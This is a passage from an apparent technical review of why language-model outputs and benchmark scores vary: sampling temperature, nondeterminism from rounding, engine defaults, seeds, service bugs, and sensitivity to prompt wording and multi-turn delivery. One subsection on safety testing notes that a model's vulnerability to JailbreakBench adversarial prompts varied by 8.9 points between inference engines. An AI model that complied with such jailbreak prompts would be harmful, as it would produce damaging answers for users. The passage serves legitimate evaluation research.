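Random sampling also does more harm in long outputs than in short answers. Roush and colleagues tested tasks with outputs of up to 8,000 tokens, such as turning a web page into a table. At temperature 1, plain sampling scored 23%, while top-p and top-nσ both scored 29%. Truncation therefore helped at an ordinary temperature on these tasks, although it had not on La Rosa's short ones.

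Too little randomness can do as much harm. On competition mathematics at temperature 0.6, six reasoning models solved 42% of the problems with top-p 0.95 but only 31% with P-less. Greedy decoding also solved 31%, and more than half of its solutions ended in a loop. P-less probably fails because of loops too, since it usually leaves a single candidate. It did well for coding agents at temperature 2 but was among the worst samplers at 0.6, a temperature that people use in practice.

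Results at temperature 2 show how the failure happens and which samplers prevent it, but they cannot predict how much accuracy a user loses at 0.7 or 1, and they do not cover closed models. La Rosa's results suggest that users can check an open-weight model without an answer key by running the same prompts at the intended temperature and at a lower one, then comparing how many answers hit the token limit or lack a final answer. In his tests, a sharp rise in these numbers between 0.7 and 1.3 identified every fragile model.

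## Repeated runs and records from systems in use

At temperature 0, a model decodes greedily, with no random draw, so it should give the same answer whenever it gets the same prompt. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, shows that it often doesn't. The company's researchers asked the open-weight model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times to "Tell me about Richard Feynman", at temperature 0 and with 1,000 tokens per answer. They got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times, so two answers picked at random matched less than 8% of the time.

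All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, but each token depends on the ones before it, so the rest of the answer could differ too.

### Why temperature 0 can give different texts

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after every operation, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230. Adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

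Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the type of chip that runs most language models, and all the results agreed to the last bit. The lab rejects the common explanation that generated text varies because a GPU's many cores finish their work in an unpredictable order.

They found that the order depends on the batch size, the number of requests the server processes together. With a large batch, each core can do whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds up the parts. The rounding in a user's answer therefore depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

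Tests with a fixed batch size mostly support this account. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five inference engines and a reference program at temperature 0, one request at a time. On tests of mathematics, science and programming, most combinations of engine and model got exactly the same score in all 12 runs. The exceptions were vLLM and LMDeploy with some of the Qwen3 models, so these engines must have another source of variation.

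Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the three operations that add up long lists of numbers, so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. The rewritten operations are slower, and in a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version of the SGLang engine that builds on this work. The results still differ between types of GPU. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) proposes to remove this difference by using only operations whose rounding follows a common standard.

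### Near ties and number formats

Under greedy decoding, a small rounding error changes the text only where two tokens are almost tied. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model on one machine setup gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another setup, both had about 46.65%, with "have" very slightly ahead, so the model wrote "have" instead of "know".

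The number format can explain a change of this size. Models usually run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. Between 16 and 32, neighboring BF16 numbers are 1/8 apart. Raising one token's score by one such step multiplies its odds against another token by $e^{1/8} \approx 1.13$, which is also the ratio of 49.75 to 43.91. One rounding step would therefore turn the lead of "know" into a tie.

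If two tokens have exactly the same score, the software has to break the tie. Pape and colleagues found that PyTorch, the library behind the reference program, always picks the token with the lower vocabulary number, whereas LMDeploy picks one arbitrarily.

Yuan and colleagues measured how much such differences affect accuracy. They ran four open-weight models with greedy decoding on 12 setups, which combined two types of GPU, either two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. They repeated this in BF16, in FP16 (a 16-bit format with finer steps) and in FP32 (a 32-bit format). The table gives the standard deviation of each model's accuracy across the 12 setups, in percentage points:

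| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, FP16 | AIME 2024, FP32 | MATH-500, BF16 | MATH-500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 | 6.0 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The paper's abstract gives the largest effect as "up to 9% variation in accuracy", which understates it. If 12 scores have a standard deviation of 9.2 points, the best and worst must be at least 17 points apart.

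The score of a model with a 50% chance of solving each of the 30 AIME problems would have a standard deviation of 9.1 points between random draws. Greedy decoding therefore made R1-Distill-Qwen-7B no more stable than sampling would have. Loops may be one reason, because a rounding difference could decide whether an answer falls into a loop and runs to the length limit. Pipis and colleagues found that this model looped in 49% of its greedy AIME answers. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, the length of its answer to a given problem had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens across setups.

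In BF16, the same model's text diverged between setups on more than 90% of the 500 problems in MATH-500, but its accuracy had a standard deviation of only one point. Evidently, either most of the changed texts led to the same answer or gains on some problems offset losses on others. In FP32, the text diverged on only 2.2% of the problems.

FP32 needs about twice the memory and time of BF16, so Yuan and colleagues propose storing the model's parameters in 16 bits and converting them to 32 bits just before each calculation. This used 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept the share of diverging answers below 3.4%.

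They also claim, on weaker evidence, that low precision adds variance when the output is sampled. With 16 sampled answers per AIME problem, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's average accuracy had a standard deviation across setups of 1.7 points in BF16 and 1.2 in FP32. With 64 answers per problem, the figures were 0.4 and 0.7, so results varied more in FP32. Ordinary sampling noise could produce a standard deviation of up to 2.3 points with 16 answers and 1.1 with 64. Rounding errors probably just keep a fixed random seed from making the draws repeat exactly. Users who average over many draws therefore have little reason to use FP32.

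Rounding also matters in reinforcement learning, where developers often generate the training text with one program and calculate the updates with another. The two programs round differently, so the text does not come from exactly the model being trained. When Thinking Machines Lab trained a Qwen model on mathematics without correcting for this, the model's reward collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly with a correction, or when both programs produced identical numbers.

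### Random seeds and small tests

When output is sampled, a number called the seed determines the random draws, so a different seed gives different answers even on the same machine. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine reasoning models with 20 seeds each on three mathematics tests. Two of the tests are small, so a single problem changes the score by 3.3 percentage points on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, and by 2.5 on AMC 2023, which has 40.

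They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds. The upper figure is too high, because independent answers to 30 problems cannot have a true standard deviation above 9.1 points. In their table of results, with ten seeds per model on these small tests, no standard deviation exceeds 9.0. The 15 points are probably the difference between a model's best and worst seeds. Even a standard deviation of 5 points is large compared with the gains of a few points that developers present as progress.

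Hochlehnert and colleagues then checked several such gains. The developers of the Open-RS models had applied reinforcement learning to R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and reported improvements of 10 to 15% on several tests. With ten seeds, the results on AIME 2024 were:

| Model | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (original) | 28.7% | 4.8 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 6.0 |
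| Open-RS2 | 31.3% | 7.7 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7% | 4.6 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 6.6 |

If Open-RS2 and the original were equally good and a researcher ran each of them once, Open-RS2 would come out at least 10 points ahead about one time in seven, given these standard deviations. Reporting only the best of several models or saved versions makes such a false gain more likely.

DeepScaleR, trained from the same model, does seem to be better. Its lead of 8.3 points is more than three times the standard error of the difference, and it also led by 8 points on the 2025 AIME problems. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for tests of this size. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the average of ten seeds has a standard error of 1.6 points, though this covers only the randomness of the draws and not the choice of problems.

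The same study ran models on five computing clusters with different GPUs. Accuracy on AIME 2024 varied by up to 8 points for an Open-RS model and 6 points for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. If each average covers ten seeds, as in most of the study, chance alone would produce a range of 4 or 5 points, so the hardware's own effect is probably smaller than these ranges.

### Hidden settings in inference engines

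The choice of inference engine can change a score much more than rounding does, mainly because engines fill in settings that the user has not specified. Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference*, compared five programs for running models. They used three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and six tests of factual knowledge and social bias. When a user specified nothing, Llama-3.2-1B ran with these settings:

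| Program | Temperature | Top-p | Top-k | Repetition penalty | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 0.6 | 0.90 | 50 | none | 20 tokens |
| vLLM | 1.0 | off | off | none | 16 tokens |
| Ollama | 0.8 | 0.90 | 40 | 1.1 | unlimited |

A limit of 16 or 20 tokens can cut off the output before the model gives its answer. Setting the limit to 256 tokens in every program, with all other defaults unchanged, reduced the variance between programs by 38%.

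The three programs based on Hugging Face shared the same weights and generation code. With greedy decoding, two of them always agreed, while the third, LangChain, changed Llama-3.2-1B's scores by 4.9 points on average only because it handles the prompt differently. Ollama changed them by 5.5 points. Gemma-3-1B's scores never changed by more than one point on average, so a test on one model is weak evidence about another.

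vLLM matched Hugging Face on the Llama and Gemma models but differed by 2.5 points on average for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Masoudian and colleagues attribute this to rounding. A hidden setting is a more likely cause, because rounding would be expected to affect all three models. Qwen's own configuration contains a repetition penalty of 1.1, which the Hugging Face programs apply by default and vLLM doesn't, and the study does not list this penalty among the settings it fixed for greedy decoding. When the researchers later sampled with a penalty of 1.1 in every program, the average difference on Qwen's factual tests fell by more than half.

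Pape and colleagues found the same kind of problem in larger models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters. On GSM8K, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 78.5% with the reference program and 61.9% with Ollama, with the same weights, prompts and requested decoding settings. They traced most of the gap to two Ollama defaults, an extra start token before the prompt and a repetition penalty of 1.1. Removing the token raised the score by 7.4 points, and turning off the penalty raised the score by 11.7 points. Chen and Wang saw a similar loss in mathematics with the DRY penalty.

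Smaller differences remained after these corrections. When Ollama stopped reusing stored calculations for the beginning of a prompt, the same model's accuracy on GPQA rose by 3.5 points, a net change of seven questions out of 198 that could easily be due to chance. No single optimization consistently raised or lowered accuracy.

Despite these differences, the five models kept the same order in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and test, because most of their scores were far apart. In the other combination, on GPQA, two models with similar scores swapped places. Individual answers were less stable than rankings. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave a different answer with Ollama than with the reference program on 27% of the GSM8K questions.

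### Default temperatures of deployed models

Default temperatures differ between companies as well as between programs. When La Rosa checked in July 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation gave a default of 1.0, the configuration of Llama-3.1-8B set 0.6, and llama.cpp used 0.8. Mistral suggests 0.15 in its descriptions of its instruction-tuned models. Models compared "at default settings" therefore run at different levels of randomness. Such a comparison may be a fair test of what ordinary users get, but it cannot show which model is more robust.

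Users cannot request greedy decoding from closed models that ignore the temperature setting, such as Claude Opus 4.7. They can measure how much the output varies by sending the same request many times, but they cannot tell how much of that variation comes from sampling, from rounding, or from changes the company makes to its servers between requests.

### Refusals of harmful requests

Safety tests often count how many harmful requests a model refuses. Repeated draws matter in these tests because a single harmful answer can cause damage. Suppose a uniform and a split model, like those in the earlier example, both refuse 97 of 100 harmful requests on a single draw. With 20 draws per request, the uniform model, which has a 97% chance of refusing each time, would answer about 46 of the requests at least once, while the split model would answer only the same three. The two models score the same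 on a single draw per request, but the split model scores higher on pass^k when a refusal counts as a success.

Repeated runs can also miss failures. If a model refuses a request 20 times in a row, its true failure rate on that request could still be as high as 14% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval).

The engine can change the result of a safety test even without random draws. Pape and colleagues tested R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on JailbreakBench, a set of adversarial prompts. The model's vulnerability varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines. Since Ollama's hidden settings caused this model's largest losses in mathematics, they may also have affected its refusals. A developer who tests a model's safety with one engine and then serves it with another therefore needs to repeat the test.

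### Faults in systems in use

Public services can also contain plain software errors. In Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company explains that three bugs intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's answers between August and early September of that year. According to InfoQ (2025), they were:

- A routing error that sent requests to servers set up for a different context length. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.
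- A wrong configuration on servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips, which corrupted the output during token generation. It affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for four days and Sonnet 4 for just over a week.
- An error in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. It disturbed the step that finds the most probable tokens, and affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

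The compiler error is the most relevant to decoding. Claude's servers normally use top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.99 or 0.999, which removes only the least likely tokens. The software has to rank the tokens correctly across several chips to do this. A related fault appeared in December 2024, when the software on these chips occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature 0.

A faulty selection step can do much more harm than ordinary rounding. Rounding usually swaps two tokens with nearly equal probabilities, but a faulty selection step can discard a token with a probability of 99%. The model's predictions are sound in that case, so testing the model on other hardware would not reveal the problem.

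Incident reports like this one prove that a fault can occur in a large commercial service and can explain how, but they don't show how common such faults are. The 16% refers to one bug, one model and the worst hour, so it is weak evidence about the average. Companies also report only the faults they discover and decide to publish.

Rare faults are hard to discover. If a bug spoils 1% of answers, a user who sends 20 requests has only an 18% chance of seeing a bad answer, and may take it for an ordinary mistake. The same bug would lower the score on a 500-question benchmark by at most about one point, which is less than the standard error of 1.8 points for a score of 80%. Bugs can also overlap, as they did here, and produce different symptoms on different platforms. Even after a company has found a fault, it may take time to establish its extent. Anthropic added Claude Opus 3 to the affected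 models on September 12 in *Model output quality* (2025), the public record of the incident.

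## Tests with reworded and reformatted prompts

Even with greedy decoding on a server without faults, a user can get a different answer by rewording a question. The size of the measured effect depends heavily on how researchers make equivalent prompts, check that the meaning is the same, and grade the answers.

### How researchers make equivalent prompts

Formatting is the easiest part of a prompt to change without changing its meaning. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) presents a grammar, a set of rules that generates prompt formats. Its basic unit is a field, made up of a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. The grammar joins fields with spaces, line breaks or other marks, and numbers lists with letters, digits or Roman numerals. Two formats are equivalent if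 they follow the same rules and have the same descriptors, ignoring capitalization. The way the formats are built guarantees that they are equivalent, so nobody has to check each prompt.

Many prompts also contain a few worked examples before the question. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates these examples, testing 30 options that included the comma, the question mark and the line break. They cite a 2022 study by Lu and colleagues in which reordering the same examples caused large swings in accuracy, and the best order for one model often did not suit another. They also cite a 2024 study by Bertsch and colleagues in which models given hundreds of examples were much less sensitive to their order.

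Equivalence is harder to guarantee when the words change. Recent studies mostly use language models to reword prompts, and sometimes to check the results. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, had a model replace words with synonyms. To change sentence structure, they used a parser to find suitable sentences, such as active ones that could become passive, and had a model rewrite them. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, had a model reword prompts in 32 ways, such as making the tone politer or having a chef or a farmer tell them. A second model discarded any version that no longer had the original answer, but no human checked its decisions.

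Some of the resulting prompts are not equivalent to the originals. In an example from Kostić and colleagues, rewriting a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow changed the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities" and the wrong option "Expectancy-value" to "Anticipation-benefit". The original options are names of theories, so a psychology student might also struggle with the new version. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) includes a synonym replacement that turns "auscultation", which means listening to sounds inside the body, into "stethoscope".

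Thakur and colleagues illustrate their method with a problem about the total thickness of four books. One rewriting breaks the problem into smaller questions, and the part they print contains only questions, without the thicknesses. The model Phi-4 replied that there was not enough information. They counted this as a failure caused by the wording, but the reply was correct if the full rewriting also left out the thicknesses.

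### Early findings

Sclar and colleagues tested LLaMA-2, Falcon and GPT-3.5 models on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. With ten formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points. Later work usually cites the maximum for LLaMA-2-13B, 76 points.

One of the largest effects was on a task where the model had to choose from four labels to name the type of stereotype in a passage. Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" in the prompt raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Choosing labels at random would score around 25%, so random guessing doesn't explain the 4.3%, but always choosing the rarest label could. The format may therefore have biased the model towards one label without affecting how well it understood the passages.

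GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points across 320 formats and a maximum of 56. With so many formats, chance could explain a median of this size but not the maximum. LLaMA-2-70B had a median of 17.1 points, but the two models were graded differently. For LLaMA, the researchers checked which of the valid answers had the highest probability. They could not see all of GPT-3.5's probabilities, so they checked whether its output began with the expected answer.

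The effect of a format was also hard to predict. The researchers made two small changes to a format, one after the other, and measured accuracy at each stage. Accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, as it would if the three values were in random order. A user therefore cannot find a good format by improving one in small steps. Formats that worked well for one model often did not work well for another, so the choice of format could change which of two models scored higher. When one of LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points with one format, switching to a different format put the other model ahead by at least two points 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both differences were statistically significant on 1,000 items.

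*State of What Art?* (2024) found that paraphrasing the prompt also changed the ranking of models. It recommends averaging scores over many prompts to measure robustness, but comparing each model on its best prompt if a developer will tune the prompt anyway.

*On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) tested each request in its original wording and in ten paraphrases, and took the best and worst scores among the eleven versions. For Llama-2-70B-chat, the average best score was about 45 points higher than the average worst score. This gap differs from the spread between formats, which compares each format's score over all requests. If each of eleven versions fails on a different 5% of requests, every version scores 95% and the spread between versions is zero. But 55% of requests have a version that fails, so the worst-case score is 45%.

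### Are the models or the graders at fault?

In September 2025, Hua, Tang and colleagues argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this sensitivity came from poor grading. They ran seven models, four open-weight and three closed, on six tests with 12 prompt templates each. They graded the answers first with standard automatic rules and then with a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which compared each answer with the correct one.

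The standard rule for scoring multiple-choice tests uses the option to which the model gives the highest probability, not the text of its answer. One of the templates asks for an answer in the form "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction will probably begin with "I", so the probabilities of the options at that point are a poor guide to its choice. Rules that compare text have a similar weakness. In NarrativeQA, a test of questions about stories, "Fifty years" gets only half credit if the reference answer is "50 years".

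Better grading greatly reduced the variation across templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The paper gives the range with the judge as 17 points, but 12 scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 can be at most about 2.4 points apart, so 17 is probably a misprint for 1.7.

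Rankings also became more stable. The table gives the average rank correlation between templates for the four open-weight models, where 1 means the same order every time. The last column comes from a separate check, in which three students graded Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions from each test:

| Test | Rank correlation, standard rule | Rank correlation, judge model | Questions with the same result under all 12 templates |
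|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |

A program can sometimes replace the judge model. For a mathematics test, the researchers used one that recognizes different ways of writing the same expression, and its results were as stable as the judge's. The judge may itself be sensitive to wording, but its grades agreed closely with the students' on most tests.

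Hua and colleagues conclude that templates have minimal impact on correctness, and their data support this for average accuracy. But on 27% of the questions in the student-graded sample, the model's answer was right with some templates and wrong with others. The averages stayed steady because gains and losses cancelled out. The models decoded greedily, so random sampling didn't cause these changes, although rounding may have caused some of them. The 27% rate is high partly because it counts any disagreement among 12 templates. The paper's agreement statistic implies that two templates picked at random disagreed on fewer than 10% of the questions overall, and on at most about 16% for GPQA.

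It is uncertain how far this explains the earlier results. Sclar and colleagues used the two kinds of rule that Hua and colleagues criticize, and their data show that the choice of rule affects the result. A single change of format moved accuracy by at least five points in 24% of cases when they matched the beginning of the output, but in 11% when they ranked probabilities. In an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, using the judge reduced the standard deviation between templates from 14.1 points to 1.8. However, Hua and colleagues tested instruction-tuned models, mostly without worked examples, whereas the largest early effects came from prompts with examples and from models without instruction tuning.

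### Later tests

The four more recent studies differ in what they changed and in how precisely they measured the effect:

| Study | Models | Change | Result | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | Four open-weight models (7 to 70 billion parameters) and GPT-4o | Character between examples | Spread on MMLU of 16 to 29 points, and 46 for GPT-4o | Small, as MMLU has about 14,000 questions |
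| Kostić and colleagues | 23 open and closed models (open ones from 0.3 to 235 billion parameters) | Synonyms; sentence structure | Average loss on MMLU of 7.7 points; 1.6 points | Loss from synonyms significant (p < 0.001) for 22 of 23 models |
| Alkaeed | Five general and medical models | Medical terms; sentence structure | Share of valid answers down 2 to 3 points; 5 to 6 points | No intervals, 100 questions per condition |
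| Thakur and colleagues | Eight open-weight models (7 to 34 billion parameters) | 32 kinds of rewriting | 74.7 points between the best and worst version of each problem | ±1.8 to ±4.4 points for individual results |

Su and colleagues found that a single character can have a large effect, but they did not regrade their answers with a judge, as Hua and colleagues did. Grading may well explain part of the effect. With the best separator between worked examples, Llama-3.1-8B scored 52.0% on MMLU, but it scored 62.8% in the tests by Kostić and colleagues, which included no examples. Adding examples should not make a model that much worse at answering the questions. The result for GPT-4o also depends heavily on the question mark, which accounts for more than half of the variance. GPT-4o scored 33.0% with a question mark between the examples, against an average of 69.3% over all 30 characters.

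The losses from synonyms are harder to attribute to grading. On MMLU, the original and reworded questions had the same number of options and the same grading rule. Closed models lost about as much as open ones, with drops of 9.3 points for GPT-5-mini and 8.8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Rewording that damages technical terms could explain part of this loss, since it makes the question harder for anyone.

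On SQuAD, where the model must find the answer in a Wikipedia passage, the loss depended on how answers were graded. Synonyms lowered Llama-3.3-70B's score by 5.1 points when the answer had to match exactly, 3.5 points when the score measured word overlap, and 1.9 points when it measured similarity of meaning. This pattern fits the argument about rigid grading, although smaller losses would be expected on the last two scores because they give partial credit. On AMEGA, a set of clinical cases graded by a language model, the average loss was 1.25 points out of 50, and only nine of the 23 models had a significant loss.

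Kostić and colleagues report that larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU. This is partly because small models scored little above the guessing rate to begin with. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, scored only 25.7% on the original questions. Measured as a share of accuracy above the guessing rate, GPT-OSS-120B lost 16% and Llama-3.2-3B lost 21%, so the larger model lost slightly less.

Their claim that leaderboards are unstable is too strong for MMLU. Kendall's τ, a correlation based on how many pairs of models keep their order, was 0.98 when words were replaced with synonyms and 0.99 when sentences were restructured. About 1% of the pairs changed order, because nearly all the models' scores fell by a similar amount. On SQuAD and AMEGA, τ was between 0.87 and 0.93, with lower confidence limits of 0.75 to 0.83.

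Alkaeed found the opposite, that structural changes did more harm than synonyms, but the evidence is weak. With 100 questions and a score near 95%, the margin of error is about four points in either direction, more than the difference in score between the two kinds of change. The structural procedure also replaces medical terms with related ones and makes reordering the sentence optional, so it doesn't isolate the effect of structure. The paper's conclusion treats the results as accuracy, but the figures match its "response rate", which it defines as the share of valid responses.

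The 74.7-point gap in *The Wording Effect* is so large mainly because of how Thakur and colleagues define it. They count a problem as solved in the worst case only if the model solves the original and every rewording, and each problem had about 20 rewordings on average. A model with an independent 95% chance of solving each version would solve all 20 versions only 36% of the time. Phi-4 scored 93% on GSM8K with the original wording and 38% in the worst case, but this doesn't mean that any single wording reduces its accuracy to 38%.

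The definition also explains most of their finding that strong models lose more from rewording than they gain, while weak models gain more than they lose. A model that already solves 95% of the problems can gain at most five percentage points.

The results for single kinds of rewriting are more informative. Across all models and tests, adding whitespace made 11.7% of previously correct answers wrong, and splitting the problem into smaller questions made 48.9% wrong. A judge model graded these answers, so rigid answer matching did not cause the errors. But the models did not answer the unchanged prompts a second time as a control, so some of the 11.7% may come from rounding. Some answers may also have been cut off. Qwen3-8B scored only 48% on the original GSM8K problems, far below Llama-3.1-8B's 83%, yet it beat Llama on both other tests, which suggests a problem with its output rather than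 its arithmetic.

To check the method, the researchers replaced the models that wrote, checked and graded the versions. The share of problems with a broken answer fell from 45.9% to as low as 34.0%. They describe this shift as within their confidence intervals, but it is more than twice the widest margin. The ranking of the eight models by fragility hardly changed, so the study is better evidence of the models' relative fragility than of how fragile each one is.

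Better grading therefore removes most of the variation in average accuracy between reasonable templates, at least for instruction-tuned models. Answers to individual questions still change, and substituting synonyms still lowers average accuracy moderately, though faulty rewording may exaggerate that loss.

### The same task over several turns

People often reveal what they want bit by bit. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions into short pieces. In one problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then adds one fact per turn. GPT-4o-mini played the user, choosing the next piece and rewording it to fit the conversation. The tasks covered programming, database queries,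 tool commands, arithmetic, table captions, and summaries.

The researchers ran 15 open and closed models ten times on each instruction at temperature 1. As a control, they gave the models all the pieces at once as a list. The models kept 95% of their performance on the original instruction, so rewording alone did little harm. When the pieces came over several turns, the models kept only 61%. Strong models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about as large a share of their performance as small ones, and the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did no better. In a further test, two models had the same problem even when the instruction came in only two pieces.

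To separate lost ability from lost reliability, Laban and colleagues looked at the ten scores for each instruction. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of these scores, and unreliability is the difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles:

$$A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

They then averaged aptitude and unreliability over the instructions. Average aptitude was 16% lower in the conversation than with the original instruction, and average unreliability was 112% higher. They conclude that the models mostly became less reliable rather than less able.

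This conclusion depends partly on the definitions. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, an instruction has full aptitude if at least two of its ten runs succeed. Suppose a model's chance of solving each problem falls from 90% to 60% per run. Its aptitude stays at nearly 100, while its unreliability rises from about 30 to over 95. A uniform loss of skill would therefore look almost entirely like a loss of reliability. The high aptitude does show that a good answer usually remains possible, so a user whose conversation has gone wrong may do better by starting again.

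Temperature 0 did not restore reliability in conversations. The table shows unreliability in points, with the simulated user's temperature kept at 1:

| Condition | GPT-4o-mini, temperature 1 | GPT-4o-mini, temperature 0 | GPT-4o, temperature 1 | GPT-4o, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 16.0 | 6.8 | 17.8 | 2.8 |
| All pieces in one list | 20.2 | 9.5 | 20.2 | 5.8 |
| One piece per turn | 49.8 | 51.0 | 41.0 | 31.8 |

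Even with the user's temperature also set to 0, about 30 points of unreliability remained. Greedy decoding does not always produce the same output for the same input, and in a conversation a small difference in an early answer can change the user's next message and everything that follows.

The models often proposed a complete solution before they had all the facts and then kept relying on their early assumptions. Another experiment supports this explanation. After the last piece, the user repeated all of them in one message, so the model had the same information as in the list condition, but its own earlier attempts were still in the prompt. GPT-4o solved 77% of the tasks this way, compared with 91% from the list alone and 59% without the reminder. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 67%, 84% and 50%. The earlier conversation therefore lowered accuracy even when the prompt contained all the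 information. This resembles the harm from wrong answers in the history that Sinha and colleagues measured, although here the model wrote the mistakes itself.

The users were simulated. Real users may notice a misunderstanding and correct it, but they may also leave out necessary facts, all of which the simulated user always supplied eventually. In a manual check of several hundred conversations, simulation errors disadvantaged the model in less than 2%.

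### Possible causes

Three explanations for sensitivity to wording recur in this research: graders or models mishandle the answer format, the changed prompt is ambiguous, or the training data covers some phrasings much better than others.

The effect of grading is the easiest to isolate. Researchers can grade the same answers twice, as Hua and colleagues did, and any difference between the two sets of grades must come from the grader.

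Ambiguity is harder to separate from the other causes. When Su and colleagues added a line that named the separator, the average score of Llama-3.1-70B on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rose from 52% to 78%. This suggests that the model had not recognized where one example ended and the next began. But the line also described the examples as multiple-choice questions with answers, which may have helped the model answer in the expected form. Another test shows that separators affect more than the form of the answer. Llama-3.1-8B had to look up an entry in a list, and its attention scores for the right entry were 25% higher when the entries were separated by line breaks instead of spaces.

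The first message in each conversation was deliberately ambiguous. The list condition rules out lost information as the main cause of the decline, and the results with the final reminder show that early ambiguity can do harm even after the user has resolved it.

Uneven training data would explain why unfamiliar synonyms lowered accuracy more than unfamiliar sentence structures did, since a model may link a fact to the usual term for it. Models may also have seen popular test questions in their original wording. But none of these studies measured how often a phrasing occurred in the training data, so they cannot distinguish the effect of training data from that of faulty rewording, which would also lower accuracy only on the new version.

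Agreement between models can help show whether a drop in performance comes from the question or the model. Thakur and colleagues found that different models mostly had trouble with the same kinds of rewriting, with an average rank correlation of 0.77, whereas Sclar and colleagues found that models agreed only weakly on which formats worked well. A rewording that removes or obscures information should hurt every model, while one model may do better with a certain separator only because of how it happened to be trained. Agreement alone isn't conclusive, because models may also have similar results if they learned from similar text. Researchers could test the rewordings directly by giving the original and reworded questions to people who know the subject. If people also did worse on the reworded questions, part of the loss would come from the questions themselves.

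## Tests with rarer, longer and altered problems

When a problem changes in more than its wording, a model may do worse because the new problem is unlike anything in its training data. Researchers can rarely check this directly for large models because they don't know what most of them were trained on. Instead, they train small models on data they made, compare problems that need the same steps but differ in how common they are, or alter well-known test problems.

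### Measuring distance from the training data

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, define the distance as $\Delta$, the total variation distance between the training problems (with their solutions) and the test problems. If the loss on one problem lies between 0 and $B$, and the model learned from $n$ examples, they claim that with a probability of at least $1-\delta$

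$$R_{\text{test}} \le R_{\text{train}} + 2B\,\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $R$ is the average loss. The proof treats the model as fixed before it sees the training examples, although training fits it to them, so the last term is too small for a model that memorizes.

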